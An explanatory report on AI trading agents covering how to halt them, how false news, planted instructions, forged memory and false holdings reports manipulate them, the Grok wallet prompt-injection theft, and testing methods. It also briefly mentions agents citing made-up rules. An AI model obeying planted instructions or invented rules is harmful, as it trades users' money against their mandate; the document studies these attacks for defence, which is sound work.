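| Cancel open orders | Continue unless the agent is paused | End if they haven't filled | Stay open, possibly without stops |
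| Close positions | Continue unless the agent is paused | May still fill and open new positions | End once the closing orders fill |
| Revoke credentials at the broker | Stop, even from a copied key | May still fill | Stay open |

According to Interactive Brokers' customer page, revoking an agent's access doesn't automatically cancel pending or partially filled orders. If an agent has ordered ten shares and four have filled when the user revokes access, the other six can still fill unless the user cancels them.

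The agent's stop orders also stay in place after a user disconnects it, but they are day orders, which expire when the trading day ends. A user who disconnects the agent on Tuesday afternoon and does nothing else will have no stop on Wednesday morning. STEWARD avoids this by placing stop orders that stay with the broker until someone cancels them, so they work even if STEWARD's software is off. AllPath's stock stops are rules in its own program, so they work only while that program is running.

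According to Robinhood (2026), customers can pause trading by disconnecting the agent, which takes one tap. Its public guidance on agents doesn't appear to cover what happens to orders already sent, and it lists a separate agent tool for cancelling an order. It is therefore safer for customers to assume that those orders stay open, and to check.

Cancelling can also fail. Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* explains that customers can't cancel orders for fractions of a share between 9:20 and 9:30 a.m. New York time. If an exchange halts a stock after Robinhood has sent it a fractional order, the order will execute when the halt ends. These rules matter for agents because an instruction such as "buy $200 of Ford stock" usually involves a fraction of a share.

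Cancelling every order isn't always safe, because some may be protective stops. As tastytrade warns its customers, removing one changes their risk immediately. Yet tastytrade's agent software can cancel orders without the simulation it requires for placing them.

For most faults, the user should disconnect the agent first, because a running agent can replace any order the user cancels. The user can then cancel unfilled buy orders, keep the stop orders, and make sure every remaining position has an exit order at the broker.

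If someone may have copied the agent's key, the user should revoke it at the broker immediately. Deleting the key from the agent's software isn't enough, since the copy would still work. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a disconnect function that deletes the key from the software but revokes access at the broker only where Robinhood supports this.

### Why selling everything can be worse

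A button that sells everything can turn a temporary problem into a permanent loss, so it isn't necessarily safer than a pause. Allio Capital's *Market Volatility Disclosure* warns that a market order may fill quickly but far from the quoted price. Suppose an agent holds ten option contracts, each covering 100 shares, that last traded at $1.20 a share. If buyers now offer at most $0.80, selling immediately brings in $800 instead of $1,200. If the agent's only fault is that it has started citing a rule that doesn't exist, the user has no reason to accept $400 less.

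The sale may also be incomplete, leaving the user with part of the position. Interactive Brokers sometimes caps the price of customers' orders to avoid disrupting the market, so an emergency order may not fill when prices are moving quickly.

An emergency program also needs to buy back any call options the agent has sold before it sells the shares that back them. One of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions, for example, has the agent sell call options every week against shares the customer owns. If the program sold the shares first, no shares would back the calls, and the customer's possible loss would be unlimited. A broker should block that sale in a cash account, but the program would then be stuck.

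A company that sells every customer's holdings at once causes the same crowding as a stop-loss shared by every account. If ten customers each sell 1,000 tokens, worth $1,000 at the current price, one after another into the earlier example's pool of 20,000 tokens and $20,000, the first receives about $952 and the last about $460, ignoring fees. If the fault is in the agents rather than the token, pausing them avoids these forced sales and gives the company time to find the problem.

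Pausing an agent is dangerous when its open positions are the main risk, because shares can keep falling while the agent is off and a leveraged position can still be liquidated. An exchange would close the 5x position after an 11.1% fall. If the user sells half and keeps all the money behind the remaining half, the exchange would close it only after a 33.3% fall. Selling half costs less in fees and slippage than selling everything, and it gives the user much more time to decide what to do with the rest.

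## False and hostile information

Stopping an agent helps only if the user can see that something is wrong. An agent that has read a false news report can make a mistaken trade while following its strategy, giving a sensible reason and staying within every limit.

Besides the user's strategy, the prompt can include news, social media posts, token names and descriptions, the agent's own notes, and a record of its holdings. Strangers write much of this text. For example, anyone who creates a crypto token chooses its name, and DX Research Group's tests with swapped names showed that a name alone can affect which token a model picks. An attacker can therefore steer an agent in four main ways without changing the user's strategy.

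| Route | What the attacker changes | Possible effect on an agent holding $300 of a chip stock |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | News, posts or prices | It sells because of an investigation that doesn't exist |
| Planted instructions | Text that the agent should only read but may obey | It sells because a stranger's post told it to |
| Altered memory | The agent's notes or trading history | It avoids the stock because of losses that never happened |
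| False position report | The holdings and cash that the agent sees | It believes it holds nothing and buys another $300 |

### False facts

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how one false post affected an agent that followed price trends in 15 US stocks. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers recorded its decision on each stock with ordinary news, then added the false post and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

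False information succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions succeeded in 14% of 3,000. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs without added text, so chance doesn't explain these results. The 14% is slightly low because a quarter of those attacks tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have. Without them, the rate is 16%.

Two short false reports of misconduct by executives worked every time on all 15 stocks. Removing the official source from one of them cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the claim was the same. Removing the urgent wording had the same effect. However, these two results come from only one report about one stock, with five repeats of each version.

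Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, seem to have found the opposite with small models that forecast events from news. False articles had almost the same effect whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. But their test changed the publisher's name on the article, while the other test removed a source from the sentence itself. Both results fit a model that responds to a report's wording without checking its source.

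Wang and Saxena gave the agent up to 240 other headlines alongside the false report, but the report still misled it every time on the three stocks they tested. The other headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false claim.

Whether an attack succeeded depended largely on what the agent already planned to do. A fake panel of price indicators changed the agent's decision in 91% of cases where it had planned to do nothing, but in only 12% of cases where it had planned to buy, probably because the real indicators already supported buying. Attacks had an average success rate of 28% in a conservative trading mode and 70% in an aggressive one. The conservative mode blocked every attack on three stocks that the agent had planned to leave alone, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on two that it had planned to buy. An instruction such as "be careful" may therefore help only in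 some situations.

Using larger models gave only limited protection. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with the strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored false items that carried a warning label, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

Wang and Saxena used newer models in their simulated market and also replayed real hoaxes. One was a fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash all sold their whole position in response every time. But when Luna was shown a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, it held in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news was unconfirmed.

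Gemini sold in response to the 2013 hoax tweet in only 28% of decisions when the text named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President." It had probably recognised a famous hoax without judging whether the claim was plausible, which won't help against a new hoax.

### What a false post costs each side

Writing and posting a false item costs the attacker less than a cent. In a backtest by Wang and Saxena, each false piece of good news led the agent to trade about $16,000 of stock. The agent had $20,000 to spend, half of it borrowed.

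The $16,000 is the size of the order, and the victim usually lost far less. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but the victim's gain or loss depended on how the market moved. A single false post raised the account's final value by an average of only $30 to $125. Repeated false good news over two months left accounts an average of $1,309 better off, on $10,000 of the user's own money, because prices drifted up and one stock did especially well. It also deepened the largest drawdown by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost an average of $309.

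The attacker profits from these trades only by trading too. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who bought before the agents did could make about $10 per agent, or $10,000 from 1,000 agents. They didn't measure this profit, and earning it would require capital and a broker.

### Planted instructions

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, written so that the model takes it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and outside data together as text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a blurred boundary between data and instructions.

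Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested both planted instructions and false news on a team of AI agents that traded Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. Analyst agents read the news and social media, researcher agents argued for and against buying, a trader agent proposed a decision, and a risk manager agent made the final one. An attack succeeded only if the final decision matched the attacker's target, and the results include only days on which the team would otherwise have decided differently.

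| Role attacked | What the attacker did | Success, aiming for a sale | Success, aiming for a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced 10% of articles with false ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Added instructions to 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Made it argue for one side whatever the evidence | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Reversed its objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
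| Risk manager | Claimed authority to suspend the risk rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

In Na and colleagues' study, planted instructions worked at least as well as false news, so the large gap between the two in *Fake News, Real Crashes* may not apply to other agents. That paper showed a single agent one false item and counted any change as a success. Na and colleagues mixed their false news with genuine posts and counted only a particular outcome as a success. Their planted instructions also told the agent how to interpret the news, which may be harder for a trading agent to dismiss than an order to abandon its task.

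The first two attacks need only a public post, while the other three need access to an agent's prompt, so the table doesn't show which role is weakest. The risk manager's result is still a useful warning because that agent was both the last safety check and the final decision-maker. Once an attacker had persuaded it to approve an order, nothing else could stop the order. Code that rejects orders above $200 isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't process the attacker's text.

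Here, too, changing a decision often didn't change how much money the account made. The attack on the risk manager worked 97% of the time on average, but the typical success left the final value of a $100,000 account unchanged. For example, an extra decision to buy has no effect if the account is already fully invested. The average loss was $43 per attempt, before trading costs.

### Why more agents don't always help

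In a team of agents, the others can outvote one that has read something false. Na and colleagues tested this safeguard with three analysts and a majority vote. With GPT-4.1 models, false news succeeded only 0.7% of the time when it was meant to cause a sale, but 44.2% of the time when it was meant to cause a purchase.

This was because the analysts often favoured buying but rarely selling. On 44.6% of the days that counted for the purchase attack, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so the attacker needed only one more vote. When the attacker reached two analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

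Wang and Saxena found a similar weakness in debate. Their attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a single agent and 74% against three analysts who discussed the news before a trader acted. The trader saw three analysts who seemed to agree, but all three had read the same feed, so their agreement added no evidence. The rate fell to 9% when an aggregator instead compared separate technical, fundamental and sentiment assessments, and the trader received a cautious summary of the false claim.

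### Altered memory and false positions

DXAP's agents kept errors in their notes even when no one attacked them, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) examines ElizaOS, software for building crypto agents that saves past transactions and shows them to the model again. A basic defence stopped direct prompt injection, but forged records in the agent's memory got past it. A record planted through the chat service Discord could also affect what the agent did for a user on X.

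A false post can affect an agent long after the post is deleted, because the agent may have saved a note about it in memory and may read that note on every later run. Wang and Saxena audited the code of seven published trading systems and found that four saved memory to disk and reused it without checking it. In one of them, planted text could imitate the marker between log entries and so add a false record of a past decision.

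*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared all four routes by introducing one fault at a time into two agents. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent followed a fixed sequence. Each agent had $5,000 in simulated money and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks using one month of past prices, with no fees or slippage.

| Fault | Adaptive agent: normal return | With the fault | Procedural agent: normal return | With the fault |
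|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.6% | 5.3% | No comparable run | 5.8% |
| Reversed instructions in the agent's own prompt | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Forged trades in saved position files | 7.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | −0.2% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% | −61.0% |

Most of these differences are in returns over a single month, so they could partly reflect luck. Yan and colleagues treat the procedural agent's 5.8% as a sign that it resisted false news, but its normal return in the other tests was only about 1%, so the runs probably differed in some other way too.

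The false report of holdings is the clearest result because the mechanism is simple. The software reported to the adaptive agent that it held none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. It made money only because the price rose. The procedural agent received the opposite error, that it always held some of a stock, so it kept selling. Its account allowed short selling, so it built up a growing short position while the market rose. Its positions averaged almost 6.5 times its capital.

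False prices can cause the same confusion. In another *TradeTrap* test, a fake data service showed the adaptive agent a crash followed by a rebound. The agent bought shares and sold them all the next day. On the third day it still counted shares it had sold among its holdings, although the attacker hadn't tampered with its memory.

### What each defence can stop

No single defence covers all four routes.

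| Defence | False facts | Planted instructions | Altered memory | False position report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sources | Stops unknown sources, but not hacked or deceived ones | Stops unknown sources, but not strangers' posts on a trusted site | Helps only if every note keeps its source | Helps if the software verifies that the reply came from the broker |
| Separating data from instructions | No protection | The most direct defence, though models can still fail | Stops notes from acting as orders, but not false history | No protection |
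| Reading positions from the broker | No protection | No protection | Corrects holdings, but not false lessons | Stops it if the connection is genuine |
| A second source before large trades | Helps if the source is independent | Can block a trade that no other evidence supports | Can expose false claims about the market | Helps if the software compares holdings with completed trades |
| Hard limits | Cap the size of the trade | Cap the trade and can block transfers | Cap the trade | Work only if the check uses the true position |

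Source checks fail if they rely on a name that anyone can copy. Lu and Zhang restricted their forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in its news collection, and false articles from unknown websites stopped having any effect. When they put approved publishers' names on the same articles, the articles moved 77% of the forecasts that the attack could have flipped, about the same as without the list.

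The software therefore has to check for itself where information comes from, for example by getting a company filing directly from the regulator. Checking the source wouldn't have exposed the false 2013 tweet, which came from the Associated Press's real account. Waiting for an official filing also means reacting late to some true news.

**Separating data from instructions** can go further than a warning in the prompt. A model that cannot place trades could read outside text and fill in fixed fields, such as the company, event and date. There would be no field for an instruction to transfer money, but a false report of an investigation would still fit the fields.

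**Reading positions from the broker** would have prevented *TradeTrap*'s worst loss. The simulated exchange kept a correct record throughout, but the agent read a false copy. A pre-trade check fails too if it uses the same false copy. For example, if a user caps a holding at $333 but the software always reports a holding of zero, every $333 purchase passes the check until the cash runs out.

**A second source** helps only while false reports are in the minority. Lu and Zhang had the model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With one false article, this cut the share of forecasts the attack flipped from 56% to 18%, close to the 12% that changed by chance. With five false articles, the attack still flipped 52%. Counting websites isn't enough, because one outlet may have copied another, or the same attacker may have written for both.

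Wang and Saxena found that requiring confirmation eliminated the effect of a false headline in the simulated market. When the confirmation check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. None of the 15 published designs they reviewed describes checking both where a report came from and whether another source confirms it.

Requiring a second source to confirm news, like requiring human approval, suits purchases better than exits. A stop that the user has already agreed to should depend on the price, not the news.

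### Why small orders can still pay an attacker

Hard limits are the only defence in the table that caps the loss when the agent acts on false information. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a $200 cap would have reduced each $16,000 order to $200. But the cap would still allow a $200 purchase based on a false report, because the asset, amount and price are the same as if the report were true, and the code doesn't check whether it is.

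An attacker can exploit this by steering many agents at once. Take the earlier example of a pool with 20,000 tokens and $20,000, and suppose 100 agents are each allowed to spend up to $200 on an approved token. Ignoring fees, the attacker could do the following.

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $20,000 | 20,000 |
| The attacker buys with $2,000 | $22,000 | 18,182 |
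| A false post leads 100 agents to buy with $200 each | $42,000 | 9,524 |
| The attacker sells everything | $35,267 | 11,342 |

The attacker receives $6,733 for tokens that cost $2,000, a profit of $4,733. If the agents then sell, they get back $15,267 of their $20,000, an average loss of about $47. Every purchase was within the $200 cap and had at most 1% slippage. The average loss is also below a $50 daily limit, so many of the agents could make the same mistake the next day.

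An allowlist with a minimum trading volume would help much more here than a smaller order cap, because the agents' combined $20,000 would barely move the price in a large pool.

The same attack works in reverse with false bad news. In their simulated market, Wang and Saxena showed that an attacker could sell short before posting a false headline and profit when the agents sold. With 400 agents, every run ended in a crash, and the agents' users lost 5.2% of their holdings. Limits on each account's losses didn't fully prevent this, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. An automatic ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sudden price fall reduced the average drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

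The freeze doesn't depend on whether the headline is true, but it also interrupts ordinary trading. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A company running thousands of agents could adjust how sharp a fall must be to trigger the freeze.

### Losses with real money

The studies of trading decisions in this section all used simulations or past prices. Attackers have stolen real money from crypto agents, but mainly by getting it transferred out.

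On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code. According to Belkin, in *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets*, Grok decoded it in a public post, and an automated trading bot treated the post as a genuine order.

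Belkin also reports that the attacker had first sent the wallet an NFT, a unique blockchain token, which switched on its permission to make transfers. This meant that a stranger could remove the wallet's limit on transfers. AMBCrypto reports that an estimated 80% to 88% of the money was returned to the wallet, although official statements hadn't fully confirmed this.

In another well-known theft, the crypto agent AIXBT lost 55.5 ETH, worth about $105,000, in March 2025. According to Zealynx, a security firm, attackers broke into the operators' control panel and ordered the transfers themselves, without deceiving the model. A model that judged news or posts better wouldn't have prevented the theft, but a ban on transfers to unapproved addresses could have.

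Attackers can also interfere with the traffic between an agent and its model. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) reports that researchers found that some services that pass requests to AI models inserted harmful code or stole credentials. The thefts included real cryptocurrency. Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* attributes a much larger loss, more than $40 million in January 2026, to altered memory in trading agents, but this claim remains unverified.

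The hoaxes of 2000 and 2013 show that false news can move markets. There appears to be no documented case of a retail trading agent losing real money by trading on a planted story. But such a case would be hard to notice, because the user would see only what looked like an ordinary losing trade, with a news report given as the reason.

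## Testing before and during live trading

An account balance can't show whether an agent lost money because of a planted story or an ordinary bad trade, or whether a profitable agent followed its instructions. Before putting customers' money at risk, a developer needs to support five claims with better evidence than past profits.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
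| The agent follows the mandate | Repeated runs on saved situations, with code comparing each order with the user's instructions | A profit or a sensible explanation |
| Limits hold when something fails | Deliberate faults, such as a lost connection, a wrong balance or two orders at once | A month in which no order broke a limit |
| Losses stay within a stated amount | A calculation from the account's rules and largest possible position, allowing for a price gap | The largest loss so far |
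| Someone notices problems | Planted faults that the staff on watch don't know about, with a record of how many they find and how fast | A screen with no warnings |
| The user can stop the agent | A drill with open positions and unfilled orders | A stop button that works on an idle agent |

A test of limits needs valid orders as well as forbidden ones, because code that rejected every order would pass a test containing only forbidden ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a system by Gong, Samawi and Medda in which the model proposes orders and separate code authorises them. The code accepted all eight valid actions and none of the 36 unauthorised ones. An agent with rules only in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36 unauthorised actions.

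Developers can test a trading agent in four stages: replay of saved situations, paper trading, trading with small sums of real money, and wider release. Mistakes cost more at each stage, but later stages can expose faults that earlier ones can't.

### Replaying saved situations

In a replay, the developer gives the model a recorded situation and checks what it would do. No money is at risk, and the developer can run the same situation hundreds of times. DX Research Group did this before launching Terminal Pro, using 3,000 situations saved with their market data, holdings, strategies and settings. According to Barton and colleagues, the group ran a version of the prompt, looked for a failure, traced it to one part of the prompt or software, made a small change and ran the same situations again. It took 60 samples at each setting level and went through 24 revisions.

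The laboratory compared the labels on its 4,900 reasoning samples with simple counts, such as how often agents traded and how much money they invested, because the labels could be wrong. It also ran its test fleets over many turns, because some faults develop only through memory. For example, a test on a single saved situation can't reveal that an agent has a habit of trading every six runs.

Sixty samples are enough to catch a common mistake, such as inventing a rule for half of all sales, but can miss a rare one. If a mistake occurs in 1% of decisions, 60 samples will miss it 55% of the time. An agent that runs every five minutes would make that mistake about three times a day.

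Reusing the same situations makes prompt versions comparable, but after 24 revisions the prompt may suit those situations better than new ones. A developer should reserve situations from separate weeks for a final test, because situations five minutes apart are nearly identical. Barton and colleagues later adopted a similar rule for their statistical tests.

Replays also have to allow for models that answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Feng and colleagues replay saved inputs with the old and new prompts and list which stocks STEWARD adds, drops or resizes. Some of those differences could be random rather than caused by the new prompt. According to *AlphaForgeBench*, models can produce completely different trades from the same data even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

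Much better repeatability is possible. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of trading agents with different personas, identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. The model ran locally, in a mode that prevents other requests in the same batch from affecting a reply. Developers who use another company's hosted model usually can't arrange this, so they should run the old prompt twice and compare the orders before testing a new one. If 10% of the orders change between those runs, a new prompt that changes 11% has probably had little effect.

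### What replay leaves out

Testing an agent on old data can make it look much better than it is, because the model may have learned in training what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that in one study, agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data. In another, a model named COVID-19 as a risk when reading company calls from 2019. Telling it to ignore later knowledge didn't help.

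The saved data can also include information that wasn't available at the time. A company's results for the quarter ending in March may come out in late April, so an agent shouldn't see them when the test simulates 1 April. Cai and colleagues prevent this by recording the date each item became available and withholding it until the test reaches that date.

They also recalculate results at up to twice the normal trading costs. In one of their tests, with 44 daily portfolio changes, a portfolio built by Qwen3-Max gained 7.4% before costs and 4.8% after them. An S&P 500 fund gained 5.8% over the same period, so the agent beat the fund only before costs. Yet researchers reported how they handled costs for only 47 of the 80 trading systems whose tests Xia and colleagues surveyed.

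Even with perfect data, an order in a replayed situation has no consequences. If the agent sells a stock, the next saved situation may still show it holding the stock. Replay therefore can't show how one bad trade leads to another, or how thousands of agents move a price together.

### Paper trading

In paper trading, the agent trades at live prices and has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions. The model can't have memorised the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Paper trading can also expose faults that no backtest would find, as it did with AllPath. Long trials can be cheap. Feng and colleagues spent $455 on model calls over STEWARD's 102 trading days.

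But a simulation can overstate an agent's returns. DXAP's paper-trading accounts charged no slippage or funding. If an agent puts up $1,000 for a $5,000 position and loses 10 basis points to slippage on each trade, buying and selling once costs $10. Ten round trips cost $100, a tenth of its money, and a paper-trading account like DXAP's would show none of that loss.

DXAP's late liquidations were a worse flaw for a safety test, because they could hide the failure the test is meant to catch. A position with 5x leverage would stay open after a 15% price fall on DXAP's paper account. An exchange that required a 10% margin would already have closed it after an 11.1% fall, when the user had lost more than half the money behind it. If the price then recovered, the paper account could show a profit on a trade that would have lost real money.

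Developers should assume pessimistic costs, use the real exchange's liquidation rules, and include open positions in the results. Barton and colleagues warn that counting only closed positions leaves out half of the positions' histories. An agent that closes nine trades with gains of $10 each and keeps one open that is $300 down has a perfect record on closed trades but is down $210 overall.

### Small real sums and wider release

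With real orders, a developer can test things that a simulation can only imitate, including partial fills, actual fees, the broker's error messages and the user's ability to withdraw permission. The developer can start with amounts small enough that losing all of the money would be acceptable, and should run the stop drill at this stage.

The cost of small orders is a poor guide to the cost of large ones. In the earlier example of a pool with 20,000 tokens and $20,000, a buyer spending $14, the size of DXAP's smallest real-money position, would pay an average of 0.07% above the starting price, while one spending $2,000, the size of its largest, would pay 10% above it. DXAP's real-money orders also came from six users, whose strategies can't represent those that thousands of customers might write.

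The company should increase the number of agents in steps, because some problems depend on how many are trading. About 45% of Terminal Pro's active agents bought FEET within one hour. In a pilot with ten agents, the same share would be four or five agents, which nobody would notice. Before each increase, the company should estimate how far each asset's price would fall if all the agents holding it sold at the same time.

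Freezing Terminal Pro's software for 21 days made the results easier to interpret but also left known faults in place. A company with paying customers can't leave a dangerous fault unfixed for three weeks, so it needs a rule for emergency fixes. After a fix, the count of days without a failure should restart for anything the fix could affect.

Making a change also doesn't show that it works. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), a study of an agent on a paper account, lists six engineering decisions that followed from its findings. Two were already in use, but the study includes no trading results from after they were introduced.

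### What a 99.9% success rate counts

Live systems can also produce impressive figures that measure only the last step. Terminal Pro's 99.9% settlement rate, for example, leaves out rejected orders. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 orders, the checks reject 200, and 799 of the remaining 800 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, even though a fifth of the model's proposals were unacceptable. Developers should publish the number of orders at each step so that customers can see both the rejection rate and the settlement rate.

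Even the last step needs a careful definition of success. In one of the laboratory's tests, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9% of tool calls had failed although the connection reported success. The software received a reply each time, but the reply contained an error, so a monitor that only counted replies would have missed all of these failures.

### What a trace has to contain

When a test finds a problem, the developer needs a trace to work out where it began. Suppose a user told an agent to sell a chip stock after a 15% fall. The stock has fallen 20%, and the agent still holds it. The table lists what the trace might show.

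| What the trace shows | Where the problem is |
|---|---|
| The user's strategy had expired the day before | The mandate |
| The strategy was active but missing from the prompt | The software that builds the prompt |
| The prompt had the right rule but the wrong purchase price | The account data |
| The prompt was correct, but the model chose to do nothing | The model or the wording |
| The model ordered a sale, but a check rejected it | The check, unless the order really did break a limit |
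| The order passed, but the broker never confirmed it | The connection or the broker |

To tell these cases apart, the developer has to save information at every step. Barton and colleagues linked each Terminal Pro decision to the user's settings and strategies, the complete prompt, the model's response and reasoning, the proposed action, the holdings, the check results and the outcome on the blockchain. For DXAP, the laboratory also looks up the prompt template and settings that applied at the time. If it used today's settings to explain last week's trade, it could blame the agent for ignoring an instruction the user hadn't written yet.

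*AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes testing a trace by checking whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. This requires timestamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, a link between the order and its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human approval or override. The most complete study in the survey recorded three of these five items.

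The agent's stated reasoning is the least reliable of these records, so a reviewer should compare it with records that the agent can't change. In an invented example from the survey, by the agent's count it has bought 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

The same example shows why a trace has to include memory. On day 1, the agent reads an altered headline and saves a note that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss prompts a review on day 9. If each order's record lists the notes the agent used, the reviewer can trace the false note back to the headline and forward to both purchases. No design in the survey keeps such a list.

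Even a complete trace can be hard to interpret. In a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, cited in the survey, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Analysis software can also have faults. The DX laboratory once used a program that read only the last message of five-message turns, so it missed most of what the agent had done.

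### How much a clean record proves

A developer may report that an agent made thousands of decisions without a serious failure. This is more reassuring the more independent chances there were for something to go wrong.

If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

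(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Even if 60 samples show no failures, the failure rate could still be about 5%. The table shows the best result each of these tests could have supported if it had found no failures of a particular kind.

| What the developer counts | Number | 95% upper bound |
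|---|---|---|
| Samples at one setting level | 60 | About 5% per decision |
| Saved situations | 3,000 | 0.1% per decision |
| Terminal Pro's decisions | 7.5 million | 4 in 10 million per decision |
| Terminal Pro's market days | 21 | About 13% per day |
| STEWARD's paper-trading days | 102 | About 3% per day |

For 21 days, 3/n gives 14.3%, but solving the original equation gives 13.3%. The calculation is hypothetical, because Terminal Pro did have failures.

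The two Terminal Pro figures are so different because its decisions weren't independent. Thousands of agents traded the same 12 tokens at the same time. Suppose their software can't handle a 50% price fall in ten minutes. Thousands of agents could fail together on a day with such a fall, but if none occurs in three weeks, none of the 7.5 million decisions would reveal the fault. For failures that depend on the market, the number of real trials is therefore much closer to 21, the number of days, than to 7.5 million.

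A rough formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If each day has m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same day, the effective number of independent trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Terminal Pro averaged about 357,000 decisions a day. If decisions made on the same day have a correlation of only 0.01, its 7.5 million decisions are equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4 in 10 million to about 0.14%. There are only 21 trials, one per day, if the correlation is 1, because all of a day's decisions then succeed or fail together.

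The right unit to count depends on the failure. Counting decisions is reasonable for failures that occur regardless of the market, such as a model occasionally writing an order in the wrong format. Counting days is better for liquidations, crowding and missed exits in a crash. Even 21 days may overstate the number of independent observations, because neighbouring days often resemble each other and the whole tournament took place in one falling market.

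A developer would need about 300 trading days without a failure, which is more than a year of stock trading, to show that the daily failure rate is probably below 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean two or three failures a year. Developers should therefore rely on the account's rules to limit losses, and they should also cause failures deliberately. They can cut the connection 300 times in an afternoon, although this tests only the faults they have thought of.

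### Telling a real improvement from luck

Trading profits are a particularly noisy way to compare agents. Barton and colleagues report that byte-identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart, so a new prompt that made $2,000 more than the old one in the same test would not have been evidence of an improvement. Timing also affects results. One setup lost $88, while an identical one running on a schedule shifted by 15 minutes made $21.

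Similar variation occurs outside trading. In *Business Arena* (2026), each model ran a simulated business ten times, and 35.2% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average result but finished one run with less money than it started with. A developer who had run it only once would probably have missed the loss.

The DX laboratory retracted three findings. One was an apparent opportunity to profit from delayed prices in a class of Hyperliquid contracts, which came from a timestamp error. The other two were claims that only a particular kind of agent was profitable. The laboratory retracted these after checking which days each group had traded, because a group that trades mostly on good days can look skilful even if it picks its trades at random.

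Checking a result repeatedly can also produce a false finding. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. In one of the laboratory's tests, the p-value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as more data arrived. A team that stopped at the first figure would have reported strong evidence of an effect. The laboratory also tried 35 overlapping definitions of a trading signal and found one that seemed to make money, which is about what chance would produce.

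Developers can avoid much of this by choosing the measure and the end date before the test starts, and by running two identical versions to see how much their results differ. They can also measure behaviour before profit. Barton and colleagues found that they could tell from a day's data which contracts agents favoured, but needed weeks to interpret profits. It is even clearer whether an agent exceeded its position limit, because code can check each order.

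### Why a new model needs new tests

In June 2026, the laboratory replayed 416 DXAP situations to compare Claude Fable 5 with two Qwen3.7 models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. It calculated each decision's regret, the gap between its result and the best result available in that situation. The models' average regret ranged only from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, a difference of 55 cents on a $5,000 position.

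The models differed much more in repeatability. In a further test, they had to choose a trade. Over three repeats of the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of contract or direction in 35% of 280 cases, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models. A loosely worded strategy can allow several trades, so a changed choice isn't necessarily wrong. All three models' choices were about as good as random ones, so consistency didn't bring better results.

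If a model usually chooses a different trade when a safety test is repeated, one acceptable answer is weak evidence of what it will do with real money, so the developer needs more samples.

The 416 decisions cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 (about 49 cents each) and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus (about 2 cents each). An agent that runs every 15 minutes would cost about $47 a day with Claude Fable 5 and $1.90 with Qwen3.7-plus. A user with $1,000 in the account could lose more to Claude Fable 5's fees than to its trades.

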